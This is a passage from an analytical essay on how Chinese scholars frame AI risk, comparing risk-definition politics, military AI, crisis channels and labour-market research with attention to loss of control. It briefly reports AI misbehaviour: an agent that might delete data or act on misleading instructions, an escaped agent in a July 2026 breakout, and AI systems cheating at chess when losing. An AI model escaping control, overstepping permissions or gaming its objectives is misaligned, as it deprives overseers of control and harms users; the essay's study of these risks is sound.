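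This order of priorities reflects the law these scholars work with. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A 2025 national standard lists 31 risks to check, in areas such as content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights and reliability. A law professor who advises companies on these rules will have far more questions about forbidden content than about uncontrolled AI.

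The dispute over robot offenders probably made the neglect worse. It was where Chinese legal scholars took uncontrolled machines most seriously, but it tied the danger to consciousness and free will. Scholars who found conscious machines absurd could then dismiss the danger along with the theory.

Under Li Qiang's broad definition of loss of control, an AI agent that deletes files against its user's wishes is already out of control, though nobody supposes that it is conscious. In early 2026 Chinese technology companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand its users and delete emails or important production data. Another official body warned that it might carry out unauthorised operations because of misleading instructions, bad settings or a hostile takeover. Regulators restricted OpenClaw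 in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security.

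## International relations scholars: who gets to define AI risk

Chinese regulators cited data security when they restricted OpenClaw. If they had cited loss of control instead, they would probably have needed different experts and different rules. International relations scholars study the same choice of how to define a risk, but among countries. A country that persuades others to accept its view of the greatest AI risk also influences which companies they regulate, which experts they consult and what they spend money on.

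### The "blank canvas"

Dong Ting, an associate research fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, makes this argument most directly in the essay *China Daily* published on 13 September 2025. That July, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Policymakers and scientists from China, the United States and Europe nodded gravely. Dong observes that countries return to fierce competition as soon as such panels end, and asks why even survival can't unite people if the threat is truly existential.

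Dong argues that defining AI risk has become part of the competition between countries. Experts can measure a nuclear weapon's blast and fallout, and climate scientists have indicators they largely agree on, but Dong calls AI "a blank canvas". Nobody can convince everyone that the greatest risk is mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination, a superintelligent takeover or something people haven't heard of yet, so countries can promote the answer that suits them.

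In Dong's account, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" (the most advanced AI models) draws attention to Silicon Valley and presents American companies as both the source of the danger and necessary partners in controlling it. European talk of ethics and "trustworthy AI" extends the regulatory expertise Europe built in data protection. Companies and professions also emphasise risks within their own expertise. OpenAI emphasises alignment, where its research is strong, and economists warn about the labour market.

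This description of the United States was already somewhat out of date. In February 2025 the American government had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and Vice President J. D. Vance said at the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In the United States, existential risk was by then mainly a concern of researchers and some companies.

Dong includes China in the argument but treats it more gently, saying that its description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance and serves humanity's common interests. Dong explains who benefits from the American account but not who might benefit from the Chinese one. Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University, is franker in *China's AI Strategy*, which calls for China to use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as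 possible to adopt Chinese AI. Countries that adopted it would probably be more receptive to Chinese safety standards too.

### Why this is not a denial

Dong's argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI can cause many kinds of harm, and some may be catastrophic.
2. Nobody can yet estimate the worst harms well enough to rank them against the others.
3. Governments have to rank them anyway, because money and attention are limited.
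4. Since the evidence doesn't settle the ranking, powerful countries and companies can promote the one that suits them.
5. Once others accept that ranking as scientific consensus, it influences markets, technical standards and even the balance of power between countries.

Dong accepts that the danger exists, and says that technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risk.

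Su and Jia give the second step a firmer basis. Regulators of nuclear technology know what the danger is, though they may not know where it is. With AI, nobody, including regulators, knows what the danger is or where it is. Su and Jia call this "shared ignorance" (共同无知).

Dong goes too far, however, in claiming that people now construct risk narratives first and then deduce the technical threats. In 1951, long before any AI company could profit from the idea, Alan Turing suggested that machines would eventually take control. The narrative may explain why a government pays attention to a threat in a particular year, but not where the threat came from.

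Dong considers a single global framework neither achievable nor necessary, and prefers "competitive governance laboratories", in which different systems of rules are tested in practice. That could work well for labelling fake videos, but it is doubtful for the worst risks because, like agile governance, it relies on learning from failures, and some failures are irreversible.

### How to recognise a strategic claim

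A risk claim is strategic if the people making it would drop it once it stopped being useful to them. Nobody can observe this directly, but their behaviour provides some evidence.

When a country calls foreign technology a security risk, it helps to check whether it holds its own products to the same standard. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao Qian, 2026) describes how the United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using it. Either country could be right about the products. The claims would look more strategic if inspectors withheld their evidence or ignored similar flaws in products made at home.

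A company's willingness to act against its commercial interests is another useful sign that its concern about AI risk is sincere. Li Yan, whose article opens the first issue of CGAIG's *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), reports that the American defence department put Anthropic on a restricted list that year. The company had refused to let the department use its models for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. The refusal is hard to explain as marketing, since it put the company in conflict with a powerful customer. But Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development, when keeping it might have been expensive. A company can be sincere about one risk and less so about another, or sincere only until acting on its concern would hurt its business too much.

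A claim is also more credible when people with opposing interests make it. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi both warn about loss of control, though they have no obvious reason to make American companies more important. Safety experts everywhere do benefit professionally from such warnings, as Dong might reply, but that is not a national interest.

None of these tests can show whether the claim is true. A motive for making a claim is a good reason to check it carefully, but people with a motive can still be right. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986, when it expected to sell the substitutes. It had helped cause the danger and was needed to control it, and the danger was real. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap", saying that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles.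 The warning helped them win votes and budgets, but the United States was actually ahead.

Countries can also emphasise different risks without any strategic motive, because they are developing AI in different ways. In the June 2026 collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (CISS, 2026) ("AI development, applications and governance in China and the United States"), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University contrasts two routes to general AI. The United States concentrates on making the best models more capable, while China treats AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy. Americans would then worry about what a frontier model might do, and Chinese officials about the effects of AI's widespread use.

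Su and Jia apply a similar distinction to historical analogies. Some people compare AI with nuclear technology because they believe the two are alike, while others do so because it supports a policy they already want. Su and Jia accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War analogy to mobilise the public against China. They also find the sincere comparison flawed, because it relies on each technology having stood out from others of its time, and two exceptional technologies may have little else in common.

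Su and Jia's main policy conclusion is that controls designed to stop nuclear proliferation won't work for AI. Uranium is scarce and enrichment plants are easy to monitor, whereas algorithms and data spread easily. This conclusion suits China, which is under American export controls, so the same test applies to Su and Jia. Their argument is sound for software that anyone can download, but weaker for the most advanced chips, which only a few factories can make.

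### Loss of control as a shared danger

Other international relations scholars start from what countries have in common. Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University want cooperation to begin with technical safety standards, which they call the "lowest common denominator" among states. Their model is civil aviation, where shared rules keep passengers safe without erasing national differences. In *Governing AI before it governs us* (2026), they propose banning AI from making wartime decisions by itself and requiring labels on AI-generated images and videos. They also want AI to help govern by spotting risks and drafting rules, while people set the goals and make the final decisions. They don't discuss loss of control by name, and relying on AI to identify its own risks could encourage passive loss of control.

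In the CISS collection, Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, says that Chinese and American experts discuss loss of control in unofficial dialogues and that many have very similar worries. She is especially concerned that governments will mistake malfunctions for attacks. As AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, officials in a crisis may have only hours to decide whether a rival's software has failed or is doing what the rival intended.

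Xiao thinks the OpenAI breakout of July 2026 shows why countries need each other. Hugging Face reportedly used an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai to help contain the escaped agent. But anyone could download that model, so Hugging Face didn't need an agreement between governments to use it, and the case is better evidence for open-source software than for diplomacy. Xiao thinks countries should first cooperate against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, and puts malfunctions second. This is probably realistic, since two rivals can agree more easily about a danger that neither of them causes.

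Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that foreign analysts link to the Ministry of State Security. In the CGAIG volume, she attributes slow progress to four "paradoxes":

- Strict safety controls can suppress innovation, while loose ones can lead to disaster.
- AI risks cross borders, but countries want different things from cooperation.
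- Measures that protect one nation's security can damage the global public interest.
- Countries agree on ethical principles but interpret them through different cultures and institutions.

These are mostly conflicts between aims rather than paradoxes. Li's response to them is unusually firm. She wants governments to define red lines for risks such as mass casualties, the collapse of society or threats to human existence. If a system crossed one, its developer would immediately have to suspend research and deployment while a third party investigated. AI also wouldn't be allowed to copy itself, improve itself or give itself more access to other systems without human approval. Dong's argument applies here too, because whoever appoints the third party will influence what it counts as a crossed line, and Li doesn't say who should appoint it.

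Even if countries agreed on the danger, they might disagree about who should deal with it. In *人工智能时代网络空间的本体重构与治理转型*, an article on how AI changes cyberspace, Cai Cuihong (2026) of Fudan University imagines a model on a cloud platform in one country that uses data from a second and a proxy in a third to send automated phishing messages to people in a fourth. The messages set off abnormal trades on an exchange in a fifth. No person planned the crucial steps, and several governments might claim jurisdiction, or none might. Cai argues that power now belongs to those who control the models, because their choices about training data, alignment and access determine what AI agents tend to do. On this view, a company can define acceptable risk by how it trains a model, before diplomats have discussed the issue.

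Cai is nevertheless fairly optimistic about China and the United States. In *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the Thucydides trap?"), she considers the theory that rising and established powers tend to go to war, and argues that shared risks, connected supply chains and cooperation between engineers turn the US-China rivalry into "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争). But a shared risk restrains two rivals only if both take it seriously and each believes the other does.

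### Weapons and nuclear command

Military AI is the clearest example of how a definition can serve a national interest. In the CGAIG volume, Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China follows the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which began in 2014. By November 2017, campaigners counted 22 states that supported a ban, mostly developing countries with little chance of leading in such weapons. The following spring, the United States argued that smart weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that existing law already applied to them. Russia wanted a flexible definition and warned against agreeing on one too quickly.

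China proposed that the term should cover only fully autonomous weapons with five features: lethality, autonomy, "impossibility for termination", indiscriminate killing and evolution (the ability to learn and change). The definition identifies a real danger, since a weapon that nobody can stop is out of control, but if all five features are required, it excludes any weapon with a working off switch. China could have supported a ban on weapons defined this way without giving up much that its armed forces were likely to want. Xu observes that Russia could use the definition to keep its options open, but calls China's position "more balanced and open".

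Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理*, a review of AI and international security, concluded that no single approach to military AI would dominate international norms in the short term. Qi Haotian of Peking University tries to explain why countries cooperate on some AI risks and race on others. Qi (2025), in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), separates how serious a risk is from how easily people can identify it. He thinks judgements of seriousness depend partly on culture, institutions and power, while identifiability is closer to an objective property. Combining the two gives four kinds of relationship:

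| | Serious risk | Less serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to identify | Joint prevention, as with AI in nuclear weapons | Joint development, as with AI in farming |
| Hard to identify | A race, as with autonomous weapons | Cautious separation, as with AI's use of electricity |

Dong treats the definition of risk mostly as a contest, but Qi's theory suggests a way to make it less contested. If researchers developed tests that reliably showed when a system was escaping control, rivals would have less reason to suspect each other and more reason to cooperate. Loss of control currently seems to be one of the serious but hard-to-identify risks over which Qi expects a race.

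But recognising a danger does not guarantee that states will show restraint. Few dangers were easier to recognise than hydrogen bombs, yet the superpowers built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

Qi's later work in the CISS collection also complicates the nuclear example. He says the hardest problem is that AI will be present in many parts of a large system of people and machines, from sorting intelligence to advising commanders, not that a machine will take over the launch decision. The leaders of China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president could still make that decision based on a mistaken warning from software. Their agreement rules out the identifiable risk but leaves this one, which is much harder to identify. Qi adds that AI could make it easier to find an enemy's hidden missiles, and a country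 that feared losing its missiles might feel pressure to use them first.

Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and that AI could bring some benefits there. He would extend the principle of human control to other nuclear powers and perhaps to the most destructive conventional weapons. He would then have experts divide the nuclear system into steps and look for the dangers in each.

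Qi has the most practical proposal, a deliberately narrow crisis channel. Officials would use it to find out whether a dangerous AI anomaly was real, whether someone had faked or disguised it, and whether it was still spreading, but not to settle who was to blame. Each side would quickly send a short form giving the time of the incident, the sectors affected, its confidence about the cause, and what it had done to contain the problem. The channel would be useful even to governments that disagreed completely about superintelligence.

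### Why unequal access counts as a security problem

Many of these scholars also regard the gap between rich and poor countries as a security risk. The idea depends on the Chinese policy principle that development is the foundation of security and security is a condition of development. A country without its own computing power, data and engineers has to rely on foreign systems, which it can't inspect and whose owners might cut off access. It is less able to defend its hospitals and banks against attackers who use AI. Automation may also remove its advantage of cheap labour before it has grown rich, which could cause unrest. Such a country also has little say in the international rules that are supposed to protect it.

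Li Yan warns that the gap could become "a new North-South problem". Jia and Wang fear inequalities worse than the earlier digital divide, and want leading countries and companies to train people and build infrastructure in other countries. Cai argues in *Global AI Governance* (2025) that developing countries are at a structural disadvantage in setting agendas, making rules and obtaining technology. She presents China's approach, which gives development and security equal weight, as an alternative to Western ones.

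The argument about defence is persuasive. Attackers can use a poorly protected network in one country to reach others, so helping that country protect itself makes everyone safer. But wider access also raises the risk that an AI agent could escape control, because more organisations will run powerful agents and some will be careless. This conflict is easy to miss because 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and a new data centre can strengthen national security without making any AI system safer.

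The argument also suits China, which wants developing countries as partners and objects to restrictions on its own access to chips. As with DuPont, this self-interest is a reason to examine the claim, much of which holds up.

### Scholarship that elaborates policy

In April 2022 Xi Jinping announced the Global Security Initiative, a call for security that is common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable. *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's plan and strategic practice for advancing global AI security governance") applies these four adjectives to AI one at a time. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan, who teach or study at a school of Marxism in Chengdu, published it in the social science journal of Southwest Petroleum University in November 2025.

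In Liu and Xu's scheme, the goal is **common security**, meaning a community in which all countries take part as equals but carry different responsibilities according to their abilities. The task is **comprehensive security**, which means protecting each state's digital sovereignty, data, algorithms and computing power. The method is **cooperative security**, or dialogue centred on the United Nations. The driving force is **sustainable security**, or development whose benefits countries share. Liu and Xu then list what China has done, including giving Zimbabwe a supercomputing centre.

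They call the plan "scientific" (科学), but support it largely with speeches by Xi, official documents and articles explaining them. They blame the worsening security environment mainly on American hegemony, and their examples of military AI come from the United States, Russia and Ukraine. Loss of control appears only near the end, in a list of China's contributions. The list includes the Shanghai consensus of July 2025 on AI that surpasses human intelligence, although Chinese and foreign scientists wrote it together.

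The article is a useful guide to how the parts of Chinese policy are supposed to fit together, and it shows that loss of control is now an approved part of that policy. It is weak evidence about the danger itself, because no event could show its scheme to be wrong. Qi's theory, by contrast, would look wrong if countries kept racing after a serious risk became easy to identify.

A scholar can work independently without opposing the government. Qi quotes Xi and supports China's position on military AI, and Sun's view of nuclear command challenges no official policy. Both support their conclusions with arguments that a reader can dispute without rejecting Chinese policy. Xiao comes closest to criticism of the government. She writes in *Foreign Policy* that Beijing hasn't publicly set out a clear agenda for its coming talks with Washington, which leaves the United States to shape "much of the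 international narrative". CISS posted the article with a Chinese translation that keeps the criticism but replaces "much of" with "to a certain extent" (在一定程度上).

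## Jobs and inequality compared with loss of control: how much attention each gets

Dong Ting observed that professions stress the risks they know best, and that economists warn about the labour market. The same is true inside Chinese universities, where the danger that gets more attention depends on the discipline. Chinese economists who write about AI study jobs and incomes in detail but mostly do not discuss loss of control. The available counts suggest that articles on AI ethics discuss threats to human agency, or AI that nobody can control, more often than unemployment. Nobody seems to have counted the two concerns across all disciplines.

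### How AI could divide income

Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), of Peking University, review the economics in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* ("How does progress in AI affect inequality?"). They rely heavily on a model by the American economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who picture production as a row of tasks numbered from *N* − 1 to *N*. Machines do the tasks up to *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, labour's share of income is

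s = N − I

Automation raises *I*, which lowers labour's share of income. New tasks that people do better than machines raise *N*, which raises it again. If labour starts with 60 percent of income, and automation lowers that by 10 percentage points while new tasks raise it by 4, labour ends up with 54 percent.

A smaller labour share doesn't have to mean lower wages, because the average wage also depends on how much each worker produces. If labour's share falls from 60 to 54 percent while output per worker rises from 100 to 120, the average wage rises from 60 to about 65. Li and Wang cite an estimate that the falling labour share accounts for about 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also describe a model in which AI can replace people so widely that labour's share approaches zero and nearly all new output goes to the owners of capital.

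AI's effect on an individual worker depends on which part of the job it takes over. If it takes the routine part, the rest requires more expertise, so pay may rise but fewer people will qualify. This may be the case for an accountant whose software enters the invoices. If AI takes the expert part, as it probably does for a translator whose software writes a good draft, more people can do the job and pay may fall. AI can also help weaker workers catch up at first, then widen the gap again once it starts doing what only the best workers did well. A study that finds chatbots narrowing the gap between colleagues this year is therefore weak evidence of what the gap will be in five years.

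*The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*, an article by Yang Tianyu on the CASS-linked Marxism Research Network, sorts AI's effects on jobs and income into three biases. Capital bias means machines replace people and labour's share of income falls. Skill bias means skilled workers learn to use AI faster and the gap between their wages and everyone else's widens. Task bias means jobs disappear in low-technology industries and appear in high-technology ones. Yang accepts that all three exist but, like other Marxists, holds that AI's effect on income depends on how its owners use it, not on the technology itself.

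Yang Tianyu then argues that capitalist countries can't carry out the obvious remedies. A basic income needs higher taxes, which would cut profits and push firms to automate more, leaving more people in need of the basic income. A shorter working week has a similar problem. A French proposal would have cut the week from 39 hours to 33 but pay by only 5 percent, raising hourly pay by 12 percent, and employers had no reason to want that. In China, by contrast, the profits of state enterprises could fund a basic income, and the Party could order firms to shorten the working day.

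The second half of this argument is much weaker than the first. A capitalist state can shorten the working week over employers' objections, as France did around 2000 when it cut the legal week from 39 hours to 35. China's government may be able to do the same, but official statistics still put the average week in Chinese enterprises at about 49 hours, well above the 40-hour standard. China's non-financial state enterprises made profits of about 4.35 trillion yuan in 2024. If they paid out all of it and invested nothing, the basic income would be roughly 3,100 yuan a year (a little over 400 dollars) per person. AI would have to multiply those profits before anyone could live on them.

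### What the job advertisements show

The best-known Chinese data come from Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University. As Li and Wang describe it, her team took about 1.25 million job advertisements posted on the recruitment platform Zhaopin between January 2018 and May 2024. They matched the duties in each to an American list of 2,087 work activities, then used an AI tool to rate how much of each activity a language model could do. These ratings gave every job an "exposure" score. Earlier researchers had mostly borrowed American scores, which can mislead because a Chinese "administrative assistant" may do different work from an American one.

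Li Shangyi's *Large language models affecting jobs* (2025) reports that editing and translation scored 0.89 in 2024, while human resources, administration, finance and law together scored 0.68. Recruitment in the most affected occupations shrank between 2022 and 2024. In Hou's *Workforce rides AI wave as new roles emerge* (2025), Zhang calls mid-skill jobs the most vulnerable, and many blue-collar jobs appear less affected. Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) reported that by June 2026 she was saying employers were hiring fewer beginners rather than laying off large numbers of people.

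Exposure, though, measures what AI could do rather than what employers use it for. China's property slump and weak consumer demand also held back hiring in those years, so AI can't account for the whole decline. Li and Wang add that online job advertisements lean towards young, educated city workers and cover low-skilled jobs poorly. Couriers dispatched by an app, for example, are mostly missing from these data.

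In the Zhaopin data, 40 to 45 percent of applications come from people whose education or profession doesn't fit the job. Caixin (2025) reported that this mismatch eased in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out. One reason given was higher barriers to entry. If so, the match may have improved partly because weaker candidates stopped applying.

A team at ShanghaiTech University is more optimistic. Its *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026) scores jobs on how well people and AI complement each other as well as on exposure to AI. Over a quarter of new online vacancies since ChatGPT's release were highly exposed. However, about 21 million vacancies, 18.6 percent of the total, came from employers recombining tasks into new kinds of job, as Yicai reported. Lu Yan and Gui Lincui (2025), in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expect AI to raise productivity but also, very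 probably, to widen income gaps and make it harder for already disadvantaged people to find work.

This research is more recent than its volume suggests. When Zhang and the economist Lu Ming spoke at a Peking University seminar in June 2024, Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, said there seemed to be relatively little Chinese work on the subject.

### Cai Fang: alignment with full employment

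Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of CASS, has probably done most to bring AI's effect on jobs to the attention of Chinese officials. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* ("Guiding AI to create more and better jobs"), Cai Fang (2025) explains why Chinese firms automated so quickly. The working-age population peaked in 2013, and average real wages rose 128 percent between 2006 and 2021, compared with 57 percent worldwide, so machines became cheaper relative to workers. By 2023 China had 1.76 million industrial robots, 41 percent of the world's stock, and it installed more than half of the new robots worldwide that year.

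Economists usually expect firms to stop replacing workers with technology once labour is plentiful again. Cai Fang fears this won't happen with AI, because it is becoming so productive that firms may keep replacing people out of habit, regardless of wages.

Cai Fang's remedy is to have AI "aligned" (对齐), a term from AI safety, with the state's employment-first strategy. He traces the idea of alignment to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Cai notes that philosophers have never agreed on whose values should count, and he chooses a government policy as the standard. He also thinks the state shouldn't be neutral between capital and labour, because workers are the weaker side, citing John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of society without knowing what place they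 will have in it.

Most of his proposals would align companies rather than machines. A model that obeyed its owner perfectly would still replace the staff if the owner asked it to. However, he also proposes a "right of final human decision" (人类最终决策权), which does bear on control. People would make or strictly review any decision on hiring, mass layoffs or how staff work with machines.

In his 2026 book, whose introduction appeared in English as *theorising AI's impact on China's employment future* (Cai 2026), Cai Fang divides the future into two phases. In the first, AI removes lower-skilled jobs and creates higher-skilled ones, so better-trained people replace worse-trained ones, even though machines appear to be replacing people. In the second, AI matches or surpasses human intelligence and tends to replace everybody, whatever their skills. He already sees early signs of the second phase.

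Cai Fang says that nearly all AI experts now find general AI plausible and believe that it could come soon. That overstates the agreement in China, where Liu Yongmou and Chen Xiaoping are prominent dissenters. It is odder that his main tools, investment in people and social protection, stay the same in both phases. Pension reform depends on a government that still decides how to distribute what the machines produce. That might no longer be true if AI surpassed human intelligence in every field, and Cai doesn't address this in his introduction.

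Cai Fang's programme for the first phase is sensible and fairly bold. He set it out in June 2026 on the front page of the Party newspaper *Study Times*. The translation, *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Cai 2026), lists training that people can return to as often as they like, minimum wages that move towards living wages, and a basic pension for every old person regardless of contributions. He thinks employers replace workers too readily because they get the savings at once, while the benefits of creating a job come later and go mostly to society. He therefore wants the state to pay firms part of those later benefits in advance. In an earlier article on social security, Cai (2025) called a related approach "distribute first, help growth" (先分配，助增长), which means using AI's productivity to support people now so that their spending keeps the economy going.

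### Di Dongsheng: from lost jobs to lost order

Di Dongsheng wants China to subsidise the spread of its AI abroad, but he is much gloomier about its effects at home. Cars replaced coachmen with a larger number of drivers, mechanics and road workers. Di thinks AI will destroy jobs without replacing them, since robots will build and repair the robots. He expects Chinese AI to hit science and engineering graduates harder than American AI does, because Chinese firms use it in factories, mines and laboratories. Students who choose engineering because it seems safe may be making a mistake.

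In his account, humanity divides into those who control AI, who live long, healthy lives, and those it controls, who are poor and ignorant and live inside an illusion designed for them. Work becomes a privilege, and most people contribute to society mainly by consuming.

Di then puns on the socialist principle of distributing income according to work (按劳分配, *an lao fenpei*). Di expects distribution according to disruption (按闹分配, *an nao fenpei*), in which the groups that most alarm the rulers get the largest subsidies. This is the most direct Chinese argument that mass unemployment could lead to a loss of social control. It does not depend on superintelligence, and Di doubts that AI will ever reach the singularity, calling the hope a consolation for American firms.

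The evidence so far doesn't support Di's claim that AI creates few new roles, if ShanghaiTech's 21 million vacancies are even roughly right. But those figures reflect the language models of the past few years, and Di is writing about what comes after them. His political argument is harder to accept. Distribution according to disruption works only if people without jobs can still frighten a government, but he has just described them as living in an illusion that their controllers designed, so they would more likely get nothing. The two halves of his argument also fit together badly, because if AI destroys jobs wherever it is used, selling it cheaply to developing countries would destroy jobs there too, and their governments might not welcome it.

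### Counting the ethics articles

Junhua Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, made the first systematic count. Zhu searched CNKI for "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理) in leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020, kept 262 articles, read them line by line and labelled every ethical issue they raised:

| Issue | Count |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 |
| Equality | 95 |
| Threats to human agency | 88 |
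| Responsibility | 58 |
| Security | 50 |
| Freedom | 49 |
| Autonomy | 42 |
| Unemployment | 41 |
| Legality | 39 |
| Transparency | 37 |

Human agency came up more than twice as often as unemployment, but this doesn't show that loss of control gets more attention than jobs and inequality, because neither label matches the concern in question. "Agency" covers the singularity, but also whether a person may marry an AI and whether AI could be a moral agent. Much of "equality" is about distribution, including unequal access to technology and the wealth of technology monopolies, though it also covers shopping sites that charge loyal customers more. If even half of the equality count belongs with unemployment, labour and distribution together come up as often as agency or slightly more often.

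The sample also comes mostly from a single year. Of the 328 articles that the search first returned, 289 were from 2020. That was two years before ChatGPT was released, and Liu Xianquan and his opponents were still arguing about robot criminals.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a Helsinki master's thesis, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025). It covers 844 Chinese articles from CNKI and 598 articles by researchers in the European Union, all from 2015 to 2024. Jiang used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify whether each article discussed each of 29 topics. These include "uncontrollability" (不可控性), which Jiang defines as AI behaviour beyond human understanding or control, and "unemployment" (失业问题), which includes the resulting inequality.

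Jiang finds that Chinese scholars emphasise uncontrollability, along with privacy, security and human autonomy. Unemployment is no longer a key concern in AI ethics in either region. Among Chinese scientists, as opposed to social scientists, discussion of severe harms grew after 2020, though only 14 of their articles were published before 2020.

The direction of the difference is plausible, but the method isn't accurate enough to support fine distinctions. Jiang checked the model against 78 articles labelled by hand. The model did worst on Chinese social science from 2020 to 2024, which accounts for 568 of the 844 Chinese articles. Its worst errors in that group were on public education and algorithmic literacy, so it may have been more accurate on the two topics compared here.

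Jiang's correction for such errors doesn't help much either. For each topic and group of articles, Jiang multiplied the model's answers (1 for yes, 0 for no) by the proportion it had got right in the hand-labelled sample, then rounded the result. If the model was right 70 percent of the time, every yes became 0.7 and rounded back to yes, but at 40 percent, every yes became 0.4 and rounded to no. The correction therefore either leaves a topic's count in a group unchanged or reduces it to zero, based on ten articles at most.

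### What a search term catches

The two studies found very different numbers of articles. Zhu's search found 39 from before 2020. Jiang, who added a second word for ethics (道德) and searched CNKI four years later, kept 137 social science articles from 2015 to 2019 alone, even after discarding most of the results. Some of the difference comes from the extra word. Some may come from journals uploading articles to CNKI late, as they often do. When Zhu repeated the search in January 2022, it returned many more articles than it had a year earlier.

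A search for "ethics" also misses most labour economics. Cai Fang's article on guiding AI appeared in a journal of labour economics and has "employment-first strategy" among its keywords. For years with many results, Jiang kept only the articles that CNKI ranked as most relevant, which would tend to remove articles by economists who mention ethics in passing. Unemployment may look minor in the ethics literature because the people who study it publish elsewhere. Jiang similarly suggests that scholars now class unemployment as an economic effect rather than an ethical issue.

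Searching for the vocabulary of AI safety wouldn't solve the problem. "Alignment" is one of Cai Fang's keywords, so a count of that word would group his article on job creation with Zeng Yi's work on superintelligence. Searching for 失控 (loss of control) would be worse, because it could return Li Qiang's glossary, an article on capital escaping society's direction, and another on rumours getting out of control online. Using a model to classify articles by meaning could cause the same kind of error. When Yang Tianyu writes that workers "no longer control the work tasks", a model might well label the passage as being about uncontrollable AI, although the AI in question does exactly what the employer wants.

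A better study would sample articles from economics, law, philosophy, Marxism and computer science in proportion to what each field publishes. For each article, researchers would record who or what has lost control of what, and how many pages deal with it. This would take a small team a few months, and nobody appears to have done it.

### How much space individual authors give

A yes-or-no count treats a single sentence on extinction like a whole article on it. Comparing a few works directly shows how lopsided most of them are:

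| Work | Jobs and distribution | AI escaping control |
|---|---|---|
| Cai Fang on guiding AI | Nearly all of 15 pages | A short passage on the singularity and a few remarks elsewhere |
| Cai Fang's book introduction | Nearly all of it | General AI appears, but as a threat to every job |
| Yang Tianyu | All of it | None; "control" means capital's control over workers |
| Di | One section of four | None; he doubts the singularity |
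| Zeng Yi in *People's Daily* | A passing mention | Most of it |

These works are not a representative sample, and a different selection could make the table look more balanced. Yao and Zhang, for example, discuss employment and extinction under one heading.

Chinese economists rarely compare the two concerns, but Cai Fang does so in a short passage. He writes that many people worry about a moment when AI escapes human control and replaces humanity as ruler of the world. He agrees that this is a problem, but says that before preparing for it, people should pay more attention to guiding AI while they still control it. He ranks the two by which comes first and doesn't say which would be worse, so the passage's length is a poor measure of how much loss of control concerns him.

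Later in the same article, Cai Fang mentions that models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning pursue their goals by almost any means, and cites a report of AI systems cheating at chess when they were losing. Safety researchers use such cases as warnings about loss of control. Cai goes on to ask how to give such models the right goals, and then turns to creating jobs.

Counting articles has the same weakness on a larger scale. Twenty studies of recruitment data may reflect how easy the data are to get. Yang Qingfeng's single article in *Social Sciences in China* probably reached more influential readers than many of those studies did. Privacy came first in Zhu's table, but few people would conclude from this that Chinese scholars consider it the worst thing AI could do.

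### Why economists and philosophers divide the subject

The simplest explanation for the gap is that researchers have more data on jobs than on loss of control. An economist can download a million job advertisements, analyze them and publish the results. There are few cases of AI escaping control, and AI companies hold the data on most of them. Chinese social scientists who want to write about loss of control therefore usually write philosophy rather than empirical studies.

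Official demand also favours work on jobs. In January 2026 the labour ministry announced a policy document on AI and employment, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. The National Natural Science Foundation, a major state funder of research, held a forum on labour-market theory in the AI era to help plan its future funding. Summarising the discussion, Yi Junjian and colleagues (2025) cite research suggesting that AI could affect over 50 percent of the tasks in more than half of occupations, and that highly paid occupations are more exposed. In a later paper on human capital, Yi and Zhou Zikun (2026) argue that existing models still can't explain how firms, workers and families will respond together, which leaves questions on which young economists can build careers.

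Jobs can be a politically sensitive topic too. In August 2023, after youth unemployment reached a record 21.3 percent, the government stopped publishing the figure for several months. A study showing that AI had put many graduates out of work would be more awkward for officials than an essay on superintelligence, which would not reflect badly on any ministry. Zhu's article contains a hint of political caution among Chinese scholars. When they gave examples of AI scandals, they named Google 41 times, Facebook 32 times, ByteDance 8 times and Baidu 5 times, and they rarely discussed the government's own systems.

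Jiang prefers cultural explanations, such as a Confucian concern for social stability that leads Chinese scholars to stress security. Confucianism may play a part, but it can't explain why economists and philosophers at the same university write about different dangers.

### Are the two concerns rivals?

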